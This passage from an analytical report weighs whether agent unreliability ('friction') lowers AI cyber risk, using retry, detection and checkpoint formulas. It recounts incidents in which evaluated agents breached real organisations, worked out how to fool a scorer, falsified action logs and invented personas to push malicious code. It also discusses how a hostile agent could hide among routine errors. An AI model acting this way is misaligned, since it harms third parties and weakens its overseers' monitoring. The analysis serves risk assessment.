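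Friction may also increase. According to Martin, Horne said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. If organisations install those patches, an agent will find fewer ways in than an equally skilled agent would have a year earlier. But the badly run organisations that opportunistic criminals look for are the slowest to install them.

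The spread of capable models also shortens a discount's life. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. Its developers can't monitor users, ban abusers or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two models from the first half of 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The newest estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, which puts the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Because AISI and Epoch measure different things, their results don't show whether the gap has started to widen again.

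An open-weight model reached one milestone sooner than that. In July, three months after Mythos Preview's first success on The Last Ones, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed the network once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 is far behind on average, but an attacker will notice the one success, and may also notice that Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it privately takes a lot of expensive hardware, which is also a form of friction.

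If the six-to-seven-month lag held for the model that OpenAI rated Critical in September 2026, an open-weight equivalent would arrive around March or April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent large jumps. But a discount that relies on a closed model's safeguards, or on the small number of people who can use a model freely, should state how long it is expected to last.

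### Attackers who have something to lose

The argument's weakest premise is that attackers lose only computing time when they fail. A failed attempt can also reveal their servers, accounts, methods or identity, and that risk belongs in L in the break-even formula. If each failure gives the criminal from the earlier example a 1% chance of exposing $20,000 worth of servers and accounts, the lowest worthwhile success rate rises from about 0.3% to 0.7%, which is still tiny. But a spy who would gain the equivalent of $1 million from a success, and who has a 10% chance with each failure of exposing tools and access worth $2 million, needs a success rate of about 17%. If the chance of exposure were 50%, the spy would need a 50% success rate.

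Whether friction deters an attacker therefore depends heavily on how often failing agents get noticed. Tests on the ranges couldn't measure this rate because there were no defenders, but AISI plans to add active defences to future ranges.

Criminals can suffer from exposure as well. RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites Operation Cronos, in which Britain's National Crime Agency disrupted the systems of LockBit, a gang that extorted money from the organisations it hacked. The agency also worked to destroy trust within the gang and damage its name, and LockBit never recovered effectively. This is good evidence that established gangs have something to lose, but weaker evidence that they would lose it through an agent's clumsy attempts, since a deliberate police operation did the damage. A newcomer with an open-weight model and no reputation has less to protect, and has no account for an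 AI company to close.

The argument applies best to opportunistic crime. An extortionist can go after any company that will pay, loses little when an attempt fails, and can try again the next day, so a low average success rate offers very little protection. The argument also bears directly on OpenAI's High threshold, which is about scaling up attacks.

The argument is weaker when the attacker wants one particular thing and can't switch to a softer victim. A spy after a certain ministry's documents can't accept another ministry's instead, and a well-guarded ministry may resemble Irregular's Elite challenges, on which GPT-6 Astra's success rate was zero. The Critical threshold concerns attacks on hardened targets, so friction matters more there. But people who go after such targets often work for governments. They can afford the largest budgets and the best scaffolds, and they can wait for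 the next model, so the points about low scores and rapid progress apply especially strongly to them.

Some goals also allow only one try. Somebody who wants to disrupt a vote count on election night can't come back the following week, so an agent that succeeds three times in ten gives them only a 30% chance. But this limit applies only to the steps the attacker can't rehearse. Constantin reports that on Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. An attacker who can get a copy of the software the target uses can let an agent do much of that work in private, where nobody notices the failures.

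## The case that unreliable agents are dangerous in themselves

Failed agent runs often have consequences. An agent can fail by altering a record it had no business touching, by paying a bill twice because the first confirmation never arrived, or by reporting that it has finished a job when it hasn't. An attacker who dismisses failed runs and a defender who is glad of them both assume that little happens when an agent fails. People who hold the third view accept that friction makes agents fail, but not that failed runs are safe.

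Small cases are easy to find. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and couldn't reverse the change. Futurism reports that an AI agent at Meta posted wrong technical advice on an internal forum without approval from the employee who had prompted it. A second employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data without permission. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, though it said that nobody had mishandled user data. Neither agent needed a dangerous skill to cause trouble, so a dangerous-capability evaluation would have missed both problems.

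### Failure in a world that doesn't cooperate

The best measurements of this kind of harm come from Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. They started with 618 tasks in a simulated set of nine everyday apps, such as changing the password on a payment account. They then kept each task and its correct outcome the same and planted up to four hazards around it, one at a time and all together:

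- Someone other than the user asks for a change to what the user wanted, as when a friend emails to suggest a different password.
- A record that the agent has to read contains an instruction unrelated to the task.
- A message invites the agent to change something in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- The agent makes a change and gets an error that doesn't say whether the change went through.

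Sixteen models made 202,290 runs. On average they completed 69.5% of the tasks when no hazards were present and 31.3% when all of them were. That drop is good evidence for the friction view, since ordinary nuisances cut the success rate by more than half. Retrying helped little. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 93% of the time in the clean version, but with all the hazards present it solved only 44% of the tasks at least once in four tries.

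But the failed runs did damage. Agents tried to change an app outside their task in 0.5% of clean runs and 17.9% of runs with all four hazards. The share of runs with an irreversible side effect outside the task rose from 1.5% to 20.0%. When an error left agents unsure whether a change had gone through, they mishandled it in up to half of the runs, usually by retrying without checking. The app refused many of these retries, but in about four in ten of the mishandled runs, the same action took effect twice.

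With hazards present, false reports of success rose from 27.4% of runs to 61.4%, mostly because agents failed more often. The share of failed runs in which agents claimed success rose only from 81% to 88%. An owner who relied on an agent's own report would therefore have missed most failures in either setting, and there were more than twice as many failures with hazards.

Better models don't clearly solve the problem. The uncertain error barely lowered the success rates of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so the newest agents seem to have learned to check before they retry. But the invitation to change another app cut Fable 5.1's success rate from 96.6% to 53.2%, and across the 16 models it lowered stronger agents' success rates more. Stronger agents also came across more of the planted messages, probably because they read more. GPT-6 Astra did best with all four hazards, at 72.5%, so the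 trend may not last.

These rates are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in general. Agents almost never strayed into other apps unless something they read encouraged them to, and Lia and Dipta wrote that material. Small design choices also changed the results a lot. A planted instruction reduced successes by 3.6% when it arrived in an email and by 24.3% when it arrived in a text message. The direction of the change is a firmer result, because the same agents did more harm on the same tasks when their surroundings became harder.

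### A security weakness without an attacker

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability "even absent adversaries". Rabanser, Narayanan and three colleagues drew this conclusion from Princeton's measurements of agents' consistency, and sent the response to the American testing centre CAISI in March. CAISI had asked about attacks on agents, hidden backdoors, and models that threaten the systems they work on even when nobody has tampered with the models. The Princeton group expected most replies to concentrate on attacks and backdoors, and wrote about the untampered models.

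Proponents of this view argue that an access rule protects a system only if something enforces it every time. If a customer-service agent approves a refund in three of five identical requests and refuses it in the other two, the company effectively has no refund rule, even if it has a written policy. This would be tolerable if the agent passed doubtful cases to a person, but most agents can't tell which tasks they are about to get wrong. Errors also range from a badly formatted answer to a deleted database, and an average success rate counts them all the same. When agents work together, one can build on another's mistake.

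Safety engineers in older industries reached a similar position long ago. Princeton researchers cite nuclear risk assessment, where a system that fails in known ways is often preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

An agent that stays within its permissions can do only the harm they allow, and for most business software that harm is limited. An agent that handles refunds can cost its owner a lot of money, but that is far from what OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm. Giving agents less access and making their actions reversible are easy ways to limit the harm further, and the Princeton group recommends ways to undo an agent's work. But in 2026 several agents did not stay within their permissions.

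### What obstacles did in the 2026 incidents

Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents under their control had attacked real organisations or people. In every case the agents ran without some of the safeguards that protect public products. Friction played a part in most of these attacks and often helped cause them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left the connection open. OpenAI reports that its models also reached the internet through a set-up error at Irregular.

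In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude turned to real targets after it had difficulty reaching its fictional one. It would have had no reason to look elsewhere if it had reached the fictional target. In four runs of one test, Claude moved on to a real company with a matching name and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, it scanned roughly 9,000 real targets and broke into one company's application.

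In the remaining incident, obstacles only slowed Claude down. It planned to publish a malicious software package, which required an account, an email address and, at first, a phone number. It tried to get money for a phone number, failed, and eventually found an email provider that didn't ask for one. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in about an hour, before the registry's automatic security checks removed it. One belonged to a security company that Claude hadn't known existed, and Claude then used that company's credentials to go further.

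Claude got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April and Anthropic didn't find it until late July. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, and says its newest model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. An older model, Opus 4.7, also recognised this but carried on.

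At OpenAI the obstacle was tasks with no known solution. OpenAI's agents were working on 898 hacking exercises, and OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. The test was supposed to keep the agents apart, but they improvised a message board in a shared service. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 22% of the set but 93% of those discussed on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing them on impossible tasks.

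A less persistent agent would have given up and harmed nobody, but training had probably taught these agents to look for ways around obstacles. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it.

The episode also continued after failure and detection. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the shared service. Engineers closed the holes they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents set up a new message board by another route. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, and went from running code on one machine to administrative control over parts of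 several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI, and found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no tampering with its public models.

OpenAI describes the event as a rare combination of circumstances. It later found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that surround its public products. An assessor could reasonably lower the estimated risk of the released product on that evidence, but this would be because of safeguards that OpenAI tested, not because of friction.

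According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the June breach happened after OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending, not during a hacking test. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, so it broke into a Medicare statistics portal instead and retrieved public and non-public data. The health agency's defences worked, but they only redirected the agent to a weaker target.

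OpenAI had logged its agent's breach of Medicare by 12 August, during a review of past runs, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that, at that stage, nobody was thought to have lost personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI was also late to find two other incidents that it rated as critical, discovering and disclosing them only months after they happened.

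Friction gave people the best protection in the AI Security Institute's tests. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with internet access on and the developers' filters off, and in 10 of those runs it found 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer recognised that the code was malicious and rejected it. Network restrictions had also led the agent to use an anonymity service, and the unusual traffic set off the institute's alarm. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alarm, about three days after the behaviour began.

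Even there, obstacles contributed to the problem. In a number of runs, the AI Security Institute had set up the task wrongly, and the agent concluded it couldn't succeed without leaving the permitted scope. In some other runs, the agent had everything it needed and left that scope anyway. The institute adds that the margin of safety was sometimes narrow and depended on an alert person, with no technical barrier as a backup.

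Across these cases, a persistent agent that met an obstacle, such as an unreachable target, an impossible exercise or a locked database, tended to go somewhere else. Harm stopped when a person or a monitoring system noticed the agent, refused it and then acted. Noticing alone wasn't always enough. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI agents that ran a message board on a German wiki and carried on after the moderators spotted them and deleted their pages.

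Nobody writes an incident report when an obstacle makes an agent give up quietly, so the recorded cases can't show how often friction prevents harm. The other 112 runs at the AI Security Institute presumably include some where it did. The causes of the recorded incidents may also be easy to fix. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* notes that both companies blame much of what happened on small operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. But organisations that deploy agents also make small mistakes and set impossible tasks, and most of them watch their agents less closely than an AI laboratory does.

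### An agent with a harmful aim of its own

None of these agents seems to have pursued harm as a goal in itself. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits the Hugging Face case if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means a model developing malicious goals. Many safety researchers also worry about an agent that secretly pursues an aim its developers never intended and would stop if they knew. Whether poor reliability makes such an agent safer is disputed.

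Those who think poor reliability makes agents less dangerous argue that a dangerous agent must act against its developers, hide what it is doing, and keep this up over many steps without a mistake that gives it away. A clumsy agent is likely to get caught early. Getting caught is also far worse for an AI model than for a human criminal, because every copy shares the same trained parameters, so one copy's mistake can get them all shut down. When OpenAI understood what had happened in July, it shut down the whole family of models behind most of the attack within days, and then stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it.

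Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the Hugging Face agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records contained small successful falsifications. Yet the agents discussed these plans openly in their written reasoning, where an investigator could read them.

How easily OpenAI found these agents is a poor guide to how easily it would find a careful one. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and showed little sign of hiding from people. An agent that did want to hide from people wouldn't deliberately crash a shared service with its traffic.

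The opposing argument is that a developer may run many thousands of copies of a model at once, so the copies get many chances to achieve an aim they all share, and one copy's failure can help the others. In July, for example, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task because the results would be useful to the rest, and others specialised in recruiting volunteers. Running many copies also multiplies the chances of detection, so the argument holds only if each failure is unlikely to give the agents away.

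Developers may well overlook deliberate misbehavior, because agents make so many innocent mistakes. Suppose one run in a thousand contains a deliberate attempt to change something outside the agent's task. At the rate of accidental changes that Lia and Dipta measured without hazards, a reviewer would find about 5 for every deliberate one, and could look into them all. At the rate they measured with hazards, there would be about 179, and the reviewer would probably begin to treat them as routine. A deliberate false report of success would be even harder to notice, because false reports are already so common.

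OpenAI's staff treated early signs as routine when they let the test continue in June and, as CSIS recounts, when they patched only the immediate weaknesses after the July outage. Other agents have already combined misbehaviour with concealment. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its scope and used some form of deception. The list leaves out any cases that nobody detected.

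A hostile agent's clumsiness therefore protects people only if somebody investigates odd failures as possible warnings and has the authority to stop the model. Otherwise, a high rate of ordinary mistakes helps the agent more than it hurts it. The 2026 agents broke in within hours, but their developers took days to months to discover the intrusions. A shutdown that late would still defeat an agent that needed years to reach its aim, but not one that had already taken what it wanted or copied itself to a computer outside its developer's control.

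The protection may also be weakening, because agents are becoming less clumsy and harder to interpret. Fortune reports that OpenAI's tests found a substantial decline in how much Astra's written reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour. Investigators had relied on that reasoning to work out what the agents in July were trying to do.

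## The arithmetic of retries, saved progress and detection

An agent's low success rate protects a target well from an attacker who gets one attempt, but hardly at all from one who gets a thousand. For most real attackers, who fall somewhere in between, the protection depends on whether the agent's failures are random or have a lasting cause, how often a failure gets the attacker caught, and how much finished work a failure destroys. A success rate doesn't measure these factors, but a few short formulas show how much they matter.

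### Failures by bad luck

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, that chance is about 50% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45.

Suppose an assessor discounts the agent's test score from 30% to 3% because of friction. An attacker who wants a 90% chance of success then needs 76 attempts instead of 7, which matters only if attempts are scarce. At $168 an attempt, the Zero Energy price, the extra attempts cost about $11,600. That might deter a casual attacker, but not a gang that expects a large ransom. If each attempt takes a month of laboratory work, however, 7 attempts fit into a year and 76 take more than six years.

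Attackers who don't care whom they hit can make each attempt on a different target. An agent with a 2% chance of getting into any one company would almost certainly get into at least one of 1,000 companies, and on average it would get into 20. With a 0.2% chance, it would have an 86% chance of getting into at least one, and on average it would get into two. The tenfold discount therefore removes nine-tenths of the expected victims but lowers the chance of at least one victim only from near certainty to 86%. Assessors can apply the full discount to extortion, where the harm adds up victim by victim, but if attackers can make many attempts, assessors can't do the same for an attack that would be a catastrophe even once.

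Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, add up harm victim by victim. They estimate the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Dividing the chance of success by ten therefore divides the estimate by ten, and a tenfold rise in attempts restores it.

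The team asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would change each factor in one scenario. The experts disagreed far more about the numbers of attackers and attempts, and about the damage, than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while the other numbers have no upper limit. Still, an assessor who adjusts a success rate for friction is refining the factor the experts agreed on most, and may be neglecting a much larger uncertainty.

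### Failures with a common cause

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N overestimates the chance of success when the same obstacle causes every failure. Suppose half of the tasks in a test are impossible for an agent, and it succeeds on 10% of its attempts at the other half. Its average success rate is 5%. The formula gives it a 92% chance of solving a randomly chosen task within 50 attempts. The actual chance is just under 50%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%.

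Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder version of this in data on mathematics problems and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of that chance over all problems shrank much more slowly, because a few problems had tiny success rates and remained unsolved after many attempts. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, about a tenth of the tasks would remain unsolved after nine attempts. If every task had a 50% success rate, which gives the same average, only about one in 512 would.

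Agents show the same pattern. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of single attempts. If its failures had been purely random, it would have solved practically every task at least once. Instead, it solved 89.35% and failed the rest, about one in ten, on all 20 attempts.

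Retrying makes up for friction that lowers the odds of success on every target, but not for friction that makes some targets impossible, and a modest number of runs may not be enough to distinguish the two. An agent that has failed a task 16 times in a row may have no chance of success or a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, since 16 failures would be expected in either case. But over 1,000 attempts, a one-in-a-thousand chance becomes a 63% chance of at least one success. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves more generally that a test with n attempts per task usually doesn't determine the success rate over more than n attempts, no matter how many similar tasks the testers add.

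If 40% of tasks remain unsolved after ten attempts each, the unsolved share after 100 attempts must lie between 0.01% (if all the tasks are equally hard) and 40% (if the unsolved ones are impossible). Some tasks do look impossible for a given model. In the data that Singh and Singh reanalysed, Llama 3 70B, which is much older than today's models, failed to solve 87 of 140 programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

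An attacker may get past such a target by switching models or varying the approach. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that older automated attacks such as worms repeat one technique, so against a given target they typically all fail or all succeed. AI may vary its approach enough to make attempts closer to independent. Repeated attempts could then be enough to breach a target that was previously out of reach.

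### Failures that end the campaign

An attacker who gets caught may not get another attempt. Suppose each failure has a probability h of leading to a detection that ends the campaign, and the attacker otherwise keeps trying for as long as it takes. Call the chance of eventual success S. The next attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − h) it fails without anyone noticing, and the attacker is back in the same position, with the same chance S. So S = p + (1 − p)(1 − h)S, which gives

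S = p / (p + (1 − p)h).

An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts and retries until caught has a 51% chance of eventually getting in if defenders catch 5% of its failures, and a 10% chance if they catch half. The table shows how far a discount for unreliability is justified at different detection rates.

| Chance of success per attempt | Defenders catch 1% of failures | Defenders catch 5% of failures | Defenders catch 50% of failures |
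|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 90% | 46% |
| 5% | 84% | 51% | 10% |
| 3% | 76% | 38% | 6% |
| 0.3% | 23% | 6% | 0.6% |

Discounting an attempt's chance of success from 30% to 3% lowers the campaign's chance of success from 98% to 76% in the left-hand column, and from 46% to 6% in the right-hand column. The odds that the campaign succeeds are the chance that an attempt succeeds divided by the chance that it fails and somebody notices. Friction and detection therefore strengthen each other, and a discount can greatly lower the campaign's chance of success on a well-monitored network but does little on one that nobody monitors.

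The formula leaves out two things. Defenders may also notice an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, which makes the attacker's position worse than the table suggests. But a criminal caught by one company can usually move on to the next. At 5% success and 50% detection, an attacker who works through 20 such companies, one campaign each, has an 86% chance of getting into at least one. Detection of this sort protects the company that detects the attack, but it protects the others only if that company shares what it learned or somebody identifies and stops the attacker.

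### What a failure erases

So far this report has treated an attempt as a single event that either succeeds or fails. A real attack has many steps, and a failure at step 20 may or may not wipe out the progress made in the first 19. An agent that crashes the machine it was working from probably has to start again, but a working password it has already stolen will usually still work the next day.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out how much this changes. They take a task of k steps that the agent must pass in order, and give it B attempts, each at a single step. If the steps are equally hard, with success probability p, the chance of finishing the task is roughly:

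- B·p^k if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, which they call full reset
- (Bp)^k / k! if the agent keeps every step it has passed, which they call full progress retention

Under full reset the agent needs k successes in a row, and such a run could start at about B places. When the agent keeps its progress, any k successes among the B attempts are enough, and there are about B^k / k! ways to choose them. Both formulas are approximations for many attempts at steps that rarely succeed. The first is accurate only when B·p^k is also close to zero, and the second only when Bp is.

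If an agent has 100 attempts at a four-step task and a 0.1% chance of success at each step, it finishes about once in ten billion campaigns under full reset and about four times in a million if it keeps its progress. Both chances are tiny, but the second is about 40,000 times the first. If the success rate at each step is 10%, Bp is 10 and the second formula no longer works. An exact calculation, still with 100 attempts, gives the agent less than a 1% chance of finishing under full reset and a 99% chance if it keeps its progress.

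Most real tasks lie in between, with progress saved only at some points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues divide such a task into the stretches between saves, each of which the agent must complete without a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, a stretch of m steps takes about 1/p^m attempts. At 10% per step, that is about 10 attempts for a single step, 100 for two steps in a row and 1,000 for three. An attacker with several thousand attempts can therefore get through many short stretches, and only a long one is much of an obstacle. The longest stretch without a save is a better guide to the difficulty than the total number of steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also prove that, when success is rare, the most efficient test divides its runs equally among the steps in the stretches that are still hard and uses almost none on the rest.

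On the 32-step chain of The Last Ones, an agent with a 90% success rate per step has a 3% chance of finishing without retries and a 72% chance with one retry per step. If the agent keeps all its progress after a failure, it needs about 36 single-step attempts on average, and a budget of 40 is enough 98% of the time. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs an average of 281. At a 50% success rate per step, the averages are 64 attempts with saved progress and about 8.6 billion without it.

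Much of the friction view rests on the argument from compounding errors, which assumes full reset. Compounding gives a defender a lot of protection if failures wipe out the attacker's work, but very little if they don't. Defenders can wipe out saved progress by changing passwords and rebuilding machines after an intrusion.

Saved progress also makes detection less effective. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 10% chance of success, and defenders catch 5% of failures and end the campaign when they do. An attacker who must start over after every failure eventually succeeds about 0.2% of the time. An attacker who keeps progress has a 69% chance of completing each step before being caught, and succeeds 23% of the time.

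Lohn extends this to many attackers. In the main example, each of 100,000 attackers must break 15 defences. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a defence, which then stays broken unless the attacker is detected. The defender detects 5% of attempts, and each time removes the attacker and repairs every defence. Lohn puts the chance of even one breach below 5%, and concludes that a few extra layers of defence can offset a very large number of attackers.

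That figure is based on every attacker having the average number of failures, which is 19 per defence. In practice, some attackers get lucky and break each defence within a few attempts, which leaves the defender little to notice. Allowing for this, a single attacker's chance of success is the detection formula's 51% raised to the 15th power, or about one in 22,000. With 100,000 attackers, at least one breach is then about 99% likely. The general conclusion still holds, because 22 defences instead of 15 would bring the chance back below 5%. But when there are many attackers, the average attempt is a poor guide to the risk, because the lucky attackers do the damage.

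### One test record, two conclusions

Testers rarely report how much progress a failure erases, though this can change what their results mean. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team tested two Gemini 1.0 models on self-proliferation, which covers tasks such as setting up an AI's own infrastructure or acquiring resources. Agents rarely complete such tasks, so the team split each task into steps and ran the agent ten times on each step, starting every run from a prepared state. On one four-step task, both models failed all ten unaided runs at every step.

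Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts a "clean sheet", their term for a record with no successes, must cover to give an assessor 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of finishing the task is at most 1%. Forty failures in a row at a step can't rule out an agent with an 8.8% chance of completing that step, because such an agent would still produce that record 2.5% of the time.

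Such an agent passes all four steps in a row about 6 times in 100,000. Under full reset, a simple bound shows that its chance of completing all four stays under 1% for up to 169 single-step attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10 attempts.

An attacker could make ten attempts in an afternoon, so whether this absence of successes is reassuring depends on whether progress survives a failure. The DeepMind team reported that a single complete run would succeed less than once in 2,700 times. It made no claim about campaigns of repeated attempts, and a reader would be mistaken to treat the figure as an estimate of what an attacker could do in a month.

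The limits of 169 and 10 refer to attempts at single steps. The record covers 166 complete runs, where each run starts from the beginning and ends at its first failure. The figures of 169 and 166 are close only because an agent this weak nearly always fails at the first or second step. A strong agent may attempt dozens of steps in one complete run, so an assessor who mixes up the units could be wrong by a factor of dozens.

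### The transfer assumption and other routes

All these limits depend on the transfer assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the agent's chance of passing the next step in a real campaign is never higher than its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. They say that the test doesn't check this. The assumption can fail because the agent learns from earlier attempts, because the prepared states differ from those the agent reaches by itself, or because a common cause affects several attempts.

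A common cause makes repeated attempts at one step less useful to an attacker than the retry formula suggests, but it makes a chain of steps easier than multiplying their success rates suggests. Suppose an agent's tools suit one network in ten, and every attempt at either of two steps succeeds on that network and fails on the others. A tester who measures each step separately, on a fresh network each time, finds a 10% success rate for both and multiplies them to get 1%, but the real chance of passing both steps is 10%. An assessor who assumes the steps are independent and multiplies their success rates could therefore badly underestimate the agent.

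The calculation also assumes that the agent must pass every step on the list in order. Real agents can take other routes, as the Medicare breach showed.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested how well an agent's success rates on individual steps predict its success rate on a whole task. They ran an agent, usually GPT-4o, 100 times on each of ten multi-step tasks, which mostly required a terminal, Python code, and some logic or mathematics. They also ran it 100 times on each step and multiplied the steps' success rates to estimate the rate for the full task. The two methods agreed well when a full run counted as a success only if the agent completed every step in the prescribed order. The true success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval of the step-by-step estimate on only one task.

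People usually care only about the result. When the team counted any run with the right final answer as a success, the step-by-step estimates were too low, and the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks. The agent was finding solutions that didn't pass through the expected steps, even though the researchers had chosen tasks in which each step depended on the one before, which should have favoured the method. They expect the bias to grow as tasks become more complex. Somebody debugging a large program, for example, can fix the errors in many orders.

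A related method gave worse estimates. When an agent can't pass a step, an expert looks at several of its proposed actions, ranked by how likely the model was to produce them, and picks one that makes progress. The estimate depends on how far down the list the expert had to go. But even the top choice counts as a probability of only one half, so an agent that handles ten trivially easy steps perfectly would get an estimated success rate of at most 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates correlated little with the real success rates and were always too low.

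The models in that study are old, and newer agents are probably better at finding unexpected routes, so the bias could well be larger now. An assessor who lowers a step-by-step estimate to account for friction may be lowering a number that was already too low. Step-by-step estimates can also be too high, because each step is tested from a clean, prepared state, while an agent that reaches step 20 on its own may have set off alarms or broken something on the way.

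*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates luck between repeated runs of one task from differences between tasks, and extra runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from luck. If an agent always beats five of ten cyber ranges and never beats the other five, its average is 50%, but its average on a different ten from the same source could easily fall anywhere from about 35% to 65%. A million more runs on the original ten wouldn't narrow that spread. If the agent's success on every range were a coin toss, 20 runs on each would be enough to pin the average down to within a few points. If the ranges don't resemble real networks, even a very precise average doesn't measure how well the agent performs on real ones.

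In some settings, testers can directly measure how well results transfer from simulation to the real world. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed matched scenarios in simulation and in real smart homes, and checked the physical outcomes instead of relying on the agent's account. An agent could complete its task in the software while the device ended up in a different state. They also used measured trials to predict where a simulated success would fail physically, and fixed the predictions in advance. The predictions beat a simple baseline in all eleven later sessions, including on a path the researchers had never physically measured. The nearest equivalent for cyberattacks would be to run an agent against real networks, with their owners' consent, and compare the results with its scores on a cyber range.

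## Tests of whether more attempts and computing power overcome failure

Testers can measure directly whether extra attempts and computing power help a failing agent succeed, and some of the clearest measurements come from the British institute's first two cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, with different limits on the number of tokens each could use. One range is The Last Ones, the 32-step company network. The other, Cooling Tower, is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment.

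Performance rose log-linearly with the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. The operator needed no particular skill for this gain, only the money for a longer run.

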